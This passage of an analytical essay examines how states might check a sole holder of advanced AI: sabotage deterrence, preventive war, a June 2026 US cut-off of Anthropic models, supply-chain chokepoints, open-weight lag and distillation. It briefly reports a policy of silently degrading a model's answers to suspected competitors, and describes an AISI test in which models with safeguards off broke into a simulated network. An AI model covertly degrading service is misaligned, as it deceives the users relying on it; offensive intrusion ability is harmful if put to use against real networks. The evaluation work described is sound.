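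Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful in that case. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If protection raised the cost from 10 to 30, a 70 per cent chance of sabotage would make the attempt not worthwhile. But protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so it could make the attempt either more or less worthwhile overall. They add that a state that carried on despite repeated warnings would have revealed its intentions, which could justify stronger action by others.

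Several researchers at RAND recommend protecting AI projects in ways that MAIM's proponents want states to avoid. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter conflict by making the US AI industry more resilient. Mazarr likewise suggests hiding, dispersing and defending it, as part of a strategy that also includes formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. On this view, the Cold War is evidence against MAIM. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and making AI projects resilient would likewise give rivals less reason to attack them.

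The analogy with missile submarines fails in one respect, which strengthens the case for MAIM. A submarine that survives an attack can only retaliate, but an AI project that survives can go on to win. A project's resilience would therefore reassure a rival only if the rival also expected the project to fall short of a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects this, because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, MAIM is unnecessary as well as dangerous. If AI systems doing AI research could produce a sudden jump in capability, fortifying a project might frighten rivals into attacking before the defences were finished.

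### Could sabotage stay limited?

Rehman and colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could escalate. Both sides reason that they will be attacked if their rival believes they are close to superintelligence, so they had better attack first.

In Powell's model, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, peaceful settlements fail once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does.

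Hendrycks and Khoja think an escalation ladder that both sides understand would reduce this danger, because a state could show its alarm with a small attack and wait for a response. They also reject the complaint by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They think those words describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence.

Covert sabotage suits this plan poorly. It is less likely to start a war because the victim may blame a technical fault, but a victim that does so gets no warning. A victim that discovers the attack may not know who was responsible and could retaliate against the wrong country. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that after a hidden cyberattack, a state might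 enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides might expect to win.

The leader also cannot easily deter sabotage by threatening to sabotage its rivals in return. A state that is losing the race would gladly see its own weaker AI industry sabotaged in exchange for sabotaging the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which might be less believable and would be more likely to escalate.

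### How likely is preventive war?

A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Estimates of how likely this is are given in words rather than numbers, so they can be only partly compared. Hendrycks and Khoja, at the high end, write that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

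Burdette and Demelash of RAND put the risk of war at the low end of the range. Their paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what would push states to attack. A version of the same study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies their framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

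Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would go to war over a technology that many of them regard as science fiction, especially if the rival had nuclear weapons and seemed to be doing nothing harmful. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. The race could also make war more likely indirectly, by worsening a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

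Part of this disagreement arises because Hendrycks and Khoja include cyberattacks that might go unnoticed in "escalation", whereas Burdette and Demelash ask about military action. Secret sabotage could be quite likely even if war is very unlikely.

For now, the evidence favours the lower estimates for war. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of defeat. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case spying would serve China better than sabotage. The nuclear record also suggests that governments would be cautious. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it. It has acted against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But none of these cases involved a rival that seemed about to gain permanent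 control of everyone else, so they are weaker evidence of what a government would do if it believed that.

Governments might have more reason to cooperate if they came to fear the technology itself. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that nobody controls, could create conditions for cooperation.

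### Once the system is trained and copied

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to work before a project succeeds. Once the leader has trained its system and stored copies in many places, sabotage can't undo the discovery. Mazarr and colleagues also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. The leader would therefore have a reason to hurry, and its rivals would have a reason to act early on weak evidence.

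Attackers could still limit how much the leader did with the system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has for running AI, as well as on how good the AI is. Suppose the leader runs a million copies, spread evenly over 50 data centres. Destroying ten centres would leave it with 800,000. Before training was complete, losing one centre might have stopped the project. To stop it afterwards, rivals would need a much larger campaign, which would be harder to keep secret and much closer to war.

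The threat of sabotage would be more useful if the first system did not give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader would then need to train a better one, probably at a few very large sites again, and rivals could threaten that project as they had the first. They could also try to steal the finished system. Theft, unlike sabotage, could end the monopoly.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on threats of sabotage, offers much less protection against a faction that takes over a system its country has already built, because foreign governments would have no unfinished project to attack. Most governments couldn't seriously threaten sabotage anyway, since they lack spies, cyber forces or missiles able to reach a well-defended country.

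A sole holder could also use sabotage to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive attacks are more likely to be used to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The holder would have better AI for planning such attacks and could attack rivals while they are still training their first comparable system, when a project is most vulnerable.

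## What leverage do states have over a holder that depends on them?

Several governments could refuse to sell the leader machines, chips or materials it needs, though few could sabotage its data centres. Those governments also depend on the leader for AI, which it could withhold in return. The United States used that power in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to the best American models for nearly three weeks.

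### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic at first limited its most advanced model, Mythos, to partners testing it for cyber defence. The company then extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), an article by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment.

Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Fable 5 was a more restricted version of the same technology for the general public. The government's letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around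 the model's safeguards. It replied that the jailbreak had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

In late June, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* calls this a government request, whereas the Carnegie article says the government barred a public release. Around the same time, the government let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to its Mythos and Fable models the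 next day. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended later.

Anthropic agreed to share information about misuse and to let the government test new models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose export controls, and the arrangement has since become close to a licensing system.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that even businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended the cut-off, and allied governments seem to have played little part in them. Since then, some governments have planned national models, others want to pool their resources, and others are looking for inputs that the United States can't do without. According to Winter-Levy, many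 have made no serious move.

The cut-off is good evidence that Washington can cut off its allies. But it was short, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so it gives little indication of how much a longer one would hurt them. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it at once, which shows how little a company can do against its own government.

### How a hub becomes a source of power

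Suppose 100 banks need to send each other payment messages. Connecting every pair would take 4,950 links, but connecting each bank to one central service takes only 100. New banks join the same service because the others already use it, and no bank can leave on its own without losing contact with the rest. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks for money and information tend to form around hubs like this one. Companies build the hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to coerce others.

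Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use the hub. It can collect the information that passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. It can also shut someone out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. In the example, a single decision would cut a bank off from 99 others.

A state can use a hub to watch or exclude other countries only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to give it orders. The United States and its allies together met both conditions for SWIFT, the main messaging service for international payments, so they could watch and exclude other countries as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could get information from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off.

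Before June 2026, AI models looked more like the internet case. The order to Anthropic showed that Washington could use export controls to exclude foreigners from a model as well. The panopticon effect would also be possible, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and a government could in principle demand such records. Nothing suggests that Washington has used them to watch its allies.

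Customers are less tied to an AI model than banks are to SWIFT. A company that stops using Claude can still deal with everyone who uses it. But switching to OpenAI or Google would not help against an American export control, because both are under the same jurisdiction as Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The United States also has authority over chips that American companies sell abroad. By November 2026 it had closed a loophole that let Chinese laboratories rent advanced American chips in other countries, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Hong Kong's index of technology shares fell by 13 per cent in two weeks.

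A company can deny people its service without any order from its government. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, notes that Ukraine had no standing to compel him. If a sole holder's AI ran a country's weapons or power grid, the holder could do much more damage by withholding it.

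### What the holder needs from others

A *chokepoint* is a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. A middle power here is a state such as Japan, France or the Netherlands, with real resources but no frontier AI of its own. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* sets three conditions for a middle power to get leverage from a chokepoint. First, the leading power must have no easy substitute. Second, the leading power must lose more from a cut-off than the supplier does. Third, the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough to matter, including retaliation in unrelated fields such as finance or defence.

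#### Lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it onto the chip. The technology took decades and tens of billions of dollars to develop. The Japanese company Canon has tried to stamp the patterns onto chips instead, but it has not made stamps that last.

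ASML easily meets Dylan's condition about substitutes, yet it gave the Dutch government little leverage over Washington. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling some of ASML's older machines to China. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both countries. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June, sooner than they would have without American pressure. The United States decided that the controls covered too few machines and extended its own rules to more of them. The Dutch later matched those rules.

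The former US officials had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation. The United States also had a stronger threat available. It could stop ASML from producing at all, because the company's light sources come from San Diego, it makes its most advanced machines under an American licence, and it relies on chips that American companies designed.

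Former officials may not want to admit that a small ally could have constrained them. The Dutch also never threatened to cut off American customers, so the case can't show what such a threat would achieve. It does show that the United States was not very worried when a friendly country that depended on it controlled an irreplaceable product.

A refusal to deliver new machines would also take effect slowly, because chip plants could keep using the machines they have. ASML could do more immediate damage by withdrawing the engineers it stations at its customers' plants, since the engineers' skills are hard to teach. But most advanced American AI chips come from plants in Taiwan. To deprive American AI companies of chips, the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan, and with it everyone else who buys Taiwanese chips.

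#### Chip fabrication and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A company without TSMC's experience would presumably need much longer to do the same. But a Taiwanese threat to withhold chips from the United States would be hard to believe, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, and TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers. A threat against China would be easier to believe, since Taiwan already follows many American export controls.

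AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. Micron could not quickly replace the other two, because a new memory plant takes several years to build. South Korea depends on American troops, so it is about as unlikely as Taiwan to impose an open embargo. But while memory is scarce, the Korean companies could serve other customers first, which is harder to prove and to punish than a refusal to sell.

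#### Critical minerals

China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking tools. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China restricted exports of rare earths and magnets, and carmakers ran into supply problems. Froman's *America is risking its biggest asset* says the threat of losing these materials helped persuade Washington to give up a general tariff of 145 per cent. The two governments agreed a truce in October 2025. Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* reports that the truce expires in January 2027 and that a summit in November ended without extending it.

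Besides the restrictions, Washington also faced pressure from the tariffs, which were costly for Americans and had alarmed bond markets. But the restrictions are still the clearest case of a supplier making a leader in AI change its policy. Rare earths earn China very little compared with its other exports, so it lost little revenue by withholding them. China could also withstand American retaliation, which the Netherlands could not.

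The same tactic has not worked on Japan. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might justify a Japanese military response. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan, but her government refused to withdraw the statement. The restrictions remain in force and Japan's stocks of rare earths are shrinking, according to Minval Politika's *Как Китай использует торговую войну Трампа в своих интересах*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. A government may give way on tariffs but not on its own security, and a sole holder would probably see its lead in AI as a security matter.

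Using a chokepoint also encourages others to get around it. Froman reports that the Trump administration has approved critical-mineral deals worth more than $40 billion since January 2025, and that American developers are making progress on strong magnets that don't use rare earths. Finding alternatives takes time. After an earlier Chinese restriction in 2010, Japan needed about a decade to cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 to 60 per cent.

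#### Energy

Iran showed in 2026 that a much weaker state can use a chokepoint against the United States. Before the war between the two countries, about a fifth of the world's oil and gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed the strait to most ships by attacking a few dozen with drones and missiles. Fishman writes in *איך מנהלים מלחמה כלכלית*, the Hebrew translation of another *Foreign Affairs* essay, that energy prices jumped and Washington changed its war aims. Froman adds that the main subject of negotiations shifted from Iran's nuclear programme and missiles to reopening the strait.

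Iran's leverage is already shrinking. About 40 per cent of the region's crude oil now avoids the Strait of Hormuz, up from 17 per cent before the war. Fishman told Kyunghyang Shinmun that he expects the Gulf states to build more pipelines and other infrastructure over the next ten years (*이란 선례 따라 ‘초크포인트’ 무기화 늘 것…우회 방법 찾아야*).

Closing the strait would do little direct harm to American AI. The United States exports more energy than it imports, and its data centres run mostly on domestic gas, nuclear and renewable power. A holder with large data centres abroad would be more exposed, because the host country could cut off their electricity immediately. American companies are building such centres in Abu Dhabi, but the Gulf states rely on the United States for protection, and Gupta notes that Iranian drones have already hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

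### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much this leverage matters depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and the other Carnegie researchers divide the possibilities by how fast the best systems improve and by the *frontier premium*, meaning how much better those systems are than open-source models and other cheap substitutes. They call the four resulting scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

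In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and a large gap separates the leaders from their rivals. One company, or a small group of companies, builds advanced AI that others can't easily copy. More computing power brings dramatic gains, and the leading laboratories learn to protect their methods and stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and moves rapidly ahead of China.

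In that world the United States would have the means and a strong motive to ration its best systems. Models would have military and cyber abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and security agencies would want few people to use these models. Allied governments might lobby for access for their own agencies, but the public would get much less access. The Carnegie researchers think the best option for some middle powers would be to control something that the frontier supply chain needs, or to create another dependence that made Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

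The names of the other three scenarios suggest how leverage would work in them. In Tiered Access (slow progress, large gap), an excluded country would have years to bargain for better terms. In Transform or Die (fast progress, small gap), nobody could withhold much, and a country's main problem would be reorganising its economy quickly enough. In Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small gap), the countries that used AI best would gain most, and supply-chain leverage would matter least.

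At the end of 2026 the world has some features of Chokepoint World. Progress is fast, and the June order showed that Washington is willing to restrict access. How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the task. On everyday work they are months behind. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a British and American test in July, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and the leading open-weight model on none. A country that mainly wants AI for its offices could probably live with a cut-off, but one that needs AI to defend its networks would be in more trouble.

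### National models, pooled projects and leverage

A country could try to avoid dependence by training its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could do this, because the cost of training at the frontier multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, if a frontier model costs $1 billion to train today, one in three years would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion. The country would still need foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states run models on their own computers, negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. That would protect a country from losing AI altogether, but the country would still be behind the holder.

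Several countries together could afford more. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to a podcast summary by Tom Reed. That is $125 billion a year, while Alphabet alone planned to spend $205 billion on AI in one year. Money may therefore be less of an obstacle than how far behind these countries would start. The United States and China together released 73 leading models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13, according to ECFR's *Capability club*, which proposes that the European Union set up such a group.

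Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus, which European countries founded together to compete with American aircraft makers, as a precedent for a pooled AI project. Airbus succeeded, but it took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing. An AI project would have to catch up much faster, and Washington could delay it by restricting chips.

Supply-chain leverage is cheaper because it builds on industries that countries already have. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for middle powers, one of which is to specialise in one part of the supply chain. A writer for Forethought suggests that because the United States needs help from countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to beat China, they should insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. But the United States would no longer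 need these countries once it had won, and the writer admits that Britain could do little about a broken promise. This is the commitment problem that Powell describes, with the allies as the declining state.

A related proposal by Leicht would have Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) calls this a recipe for further capture. Her objection is strongest where the arrangement gives the Americans something they can keep, such as data or know-how. A supplier of machines or chips is in a better position, because its customer continues to need it.

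The three approaches also work on different timescales. Leverage is available now but may not last, whereas a pooled project would offer nothing for several years and might then reduce the need for leverage. A group of countries could use its position in the supply chain to secure chips for a joint model. That would be more useful than asking for access to somebody else's model, because the owner can withdraw that access quickly.

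### Buying off the suppliers

A holder facing several suppliers would try to deal with them one at a time, as China has done with some success. According to Minval Politika's summary of an essay, the United States largely stayed out of it when China put pressure on Japan. When the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked Donald Trump in June 2026 to join forces against Chinese threats to Europe, the United States again stayed out, and the Europeans chose to negotiate with Beijing. The essay proposes an alliance, modelled on NATO, that would treat economic pressure on one member as pressure on all.

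If two members of a coalition sell the same thing, as Samsung and SK Hynix do with memory, the holder may need to win over only one of them. But when each member sells something different that the holder can't do without, any one of them can stop production, so the holder would have to satisfy them all. A coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would therefore be harder to buy off than a military alliance of similar countries. It would be no harder to frighten, though, since the holder could single out whichever member depended most on the holder's protection.

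Withholding supplies also hurts the supplier. In 2024 ASML expected the limits on selling its better machines to cut its equipment sales in China by 10 to 15 per cent, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*. A boycott of every plant that makes chips for American AI companies would cost ASML most of its business. A government might accept that loss to prevent foreign domination, but probably not in a dispute over the price of AI services, and the holder would know this.

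The holder might also respond by taking control of the supplier. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, mentions a scenario by European researchers in which Washington comes to see losing control of ASML's machines as a danger like nuclear proliferation and tries to impose joint control of the company. Farrell worries more broadly that countries collecting chokepoints for their own safety make others feel threatened and do the same, which leaves everyone less secure. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends that allies hold chokepoints jointly and keep them as a deterrent instead of using them routinely. Deterrence avoids some of the erosion that Froman describes, but a large enough threat would still give the holder reason to look for substitutes.

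### Could AI replace the supplier?

Advanced AI could shorten that search. Suppose replacing ASML would normally take 15 years, ten for research and design and five for building and testing. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, replacement would take six years. Making it 100 times faster would save less than another year, because building and testing would still take five. The supplier's leverage would last about as long as the physical work, unless robots sped up that work too.

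Some of the knowledge would be hard to get from documents. ASML's engineers, for example, learn by experience how to replace the wiring around the nozzle of the light source. The holder would have to hire people who know such details or have its AI rediscover them by experiment. Rare earths might be easier to replace, since AI could help find other materials for magnets, but someone would still have to build the factories.

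Even five years could be far too long for the holder if it needed new chips to stay ahead, but would matter much less if it already had enough chips for an intelligence explosion. A lithography embargo imposed then would reduce the supply of new chips only gradually, while the AI kept improving using the chips the holder already had. To limit such a holder, suppliers would have to act before it built up that stock, when they could not be sure it would ever become a sole holder and the sales were still earning them large profits.

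## Does spreading the technology widely offset the lead?

Most countries have no irreplaceable machine or metal to withhold from a sole holder. They would still be safer if the technology spread widely enough that no one held it alone, but how much safer depends on what spreads. A hospital that subscribes to Claude, a university that has downloaded Kimi K3 and a country with its own large data centres can all use advanced AI. The holder could cut off the hospital immediately, but could do much less to the other two.

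### Access, weights, methods and computing power

| What spreads | What it lets the recipient do | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Use the newest model on sale without owning any chips | The seller's continued permission |
| Published weights | Run and modify a model indefinitely | Chips to run it on, and somebody to publish the next one |
| Knowledge of methods | Train models of its own | Chips, data and skilled staff |
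| Computing power | Run many copies of a model, or train one | A model, or the knowledge of how to make one |

Paid access is the fastest way to get a good model, but it is also the easiest to lose, as the June 2026 cut-off showed. A company can also make its service worse without telling the customer. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

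Nobody can recall published weights. People can copy them and run them on private computers, where the developer can't monitor the model or switch it off, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). But weights alone aren't enough to repeat a model's training. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires in its definition of open-source AI. A country relying on such models could adapt each one, but would have to wait for somebody else to publish the next.

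Running the best open-weight models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. Users without the hardware can rent it, and many hosting companies can offer the same weights, so no single supplier can cut everyone off. Hosting can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 to run with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it used for comparison.

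Even if everyone had the same model weights, some could run far more copies than others. The United States has 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has 15 per cent, so the United States could run five times as many copies as China. All other countries together could run a tenth of the total.

### The case for openness

Konwinski compares AI with railways, electricity and above all the internet. The internet could have become a closed system run by a few telephone and computer companies. He argues that it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on without permission. AI is going the other way. Universities made many of the early breakthroughs but can hardly get access to the systems built on them. He also thinks secrecy is bad for safety, because aviation and medicine became safer by letting outsiders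 find mistakes.

His remedy is a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He doesn't want "openness at all costs", and he accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest laboratories. That would make it a poor substitute for a rival at the frontier, but it could still give the public a large group of experts who understand the holder's technology and don't work for the holder. Few governments have such a group now.

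The internet is an awkward precedent, though, because training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, while copying a protocol costs nothing. A handful of companies also came to dominate search, social media and cloud computing even though the underlying protocols stayed open.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues instead in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that it matters which technologies spread. Where attacking is easy, people end up under whoever is strongest, either because that actor conquers them or because they need its protection. Small groups can look after themselves where defending is easy, as the Swiss long did in their mountains. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence and need no central authority to run them. His examples include encryption, software mathematically proven to work as intended, and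 air filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop diseases from spreading indoors.

This goes further than publishing models, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Defensive tools such as air filters are of little use to attackers. If defence became cheap enough, a lead in AI would be worth less to the holder even if nobody caught up. But Buterin's approach suits some threats much better than others. Against misinformation, he recommends tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to public posts. Such tools would do little against an AI system that talks to each person in private.

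### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement of the lag. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had published a better open-weight model since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to use Chinese models is therefore about six months behind instead of three.

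Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That is hard to believe, because many open-weight developers learn from the closed models they are trying to match.

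Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but it also depends on the length of the task. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks, but nearly seven months behind in a simulated break-in of 32 steps. AISI considers the break-in result weaker evidence because it has fewer long exercises than short tasks.

These models come from followers, which publish their weights partly to win users, while the leading companies keep their best weights private. Followers could become less open. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of the research firm RedMonk's analysis, reports that Meta used to publish its Llama models but has kept the newer Muse Spark closed, and that Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Governments may also intervene. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might forbid American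 companies to use Chinese models, and 235 firms signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

Open-weight models can bring the public only as close to the leader as the best follower willing to publish its weights. If the leader pulled far ahead of every follower, open-weight models would fall behind too.

### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers can shorten the lag by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the expensive American model has to answer a hard question only once, and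 the Chinese team can then reuse the answer.

Reuters found this and other cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries the review in full. It shows that distillation has moved from universities into ordinary industrial use, but not how many months it has saved. An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants to restrict the practice and Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

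The next year may settle some of this, because American companies are making their models harder to distil, partly by hiding how the models reason. But tighter American chip rules are taking effect at the same time. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because of those rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. If the lag grows, it will be hard to know which restriction caused it.

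Distillation has two limits as a counterweight. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on others' breakthroughs. It also works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model, and a sole holder could keep that model to itself.

### Can an older system defend against a newer one?

Suppose the public had good models that were always a few months behind the holder's. If Amodei is right that countermeasures need comparably powerful AI, these models would hardly help, and counterbalancing the holder would depend on having rivals at the frontier. He means comparable in number as well as ability, since a country also needs as many drones as the holder has.

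#### The December 2026 test

In December 2026, AISI published the results of a test of whether AI models could take control of the part of a simulated company network that held the company's research. The network, called Zero Energy, was the hardest AISI had built so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that each model started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI had not planted a route for it to find.

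In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June, and GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's list by late October, so they were at most about four months apart. That gap is no longer than the usual lag of open-weight models, yet GPT-5.6 never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. A modest improvement can have this effect when a task has many steps. A model that completes each step of a 20-step break-in 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about 1 per cent of its runs, while one that completes each step 99 per cent of the time succeeds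 in 82 per cent.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections for passwords. The software had no updates from September 2026 or later. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

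Amodei's claim is about contests between attackers and defenders, but Zero Energy measured only attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that it is a much weaker attacker than GPT-6 Astra. A better test of the claim would give GPT-5.6 Sol a week to find and repair the network's weaknesses, have GPT-6 Astra attack it, and compare the result with an attack on a network that GPT-6 Astra had repaired. AISI plans to isolate the next version of the network more strictly and start some runs from outside it, which will make it a better test of attack.

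#### Where weaker tools might be enough

Defenders can reduce a more capable attacker's advantage by repairing flaws before an attack, since no attacker can use a repaired flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the holder's model can find all of them while an older model can find 90. If the program's owner uses the older model to find and repair those 90, the holder has only ten left to use. One of them may still be enough to get in, so the owner would also want to make it hard for an intruder to get further.

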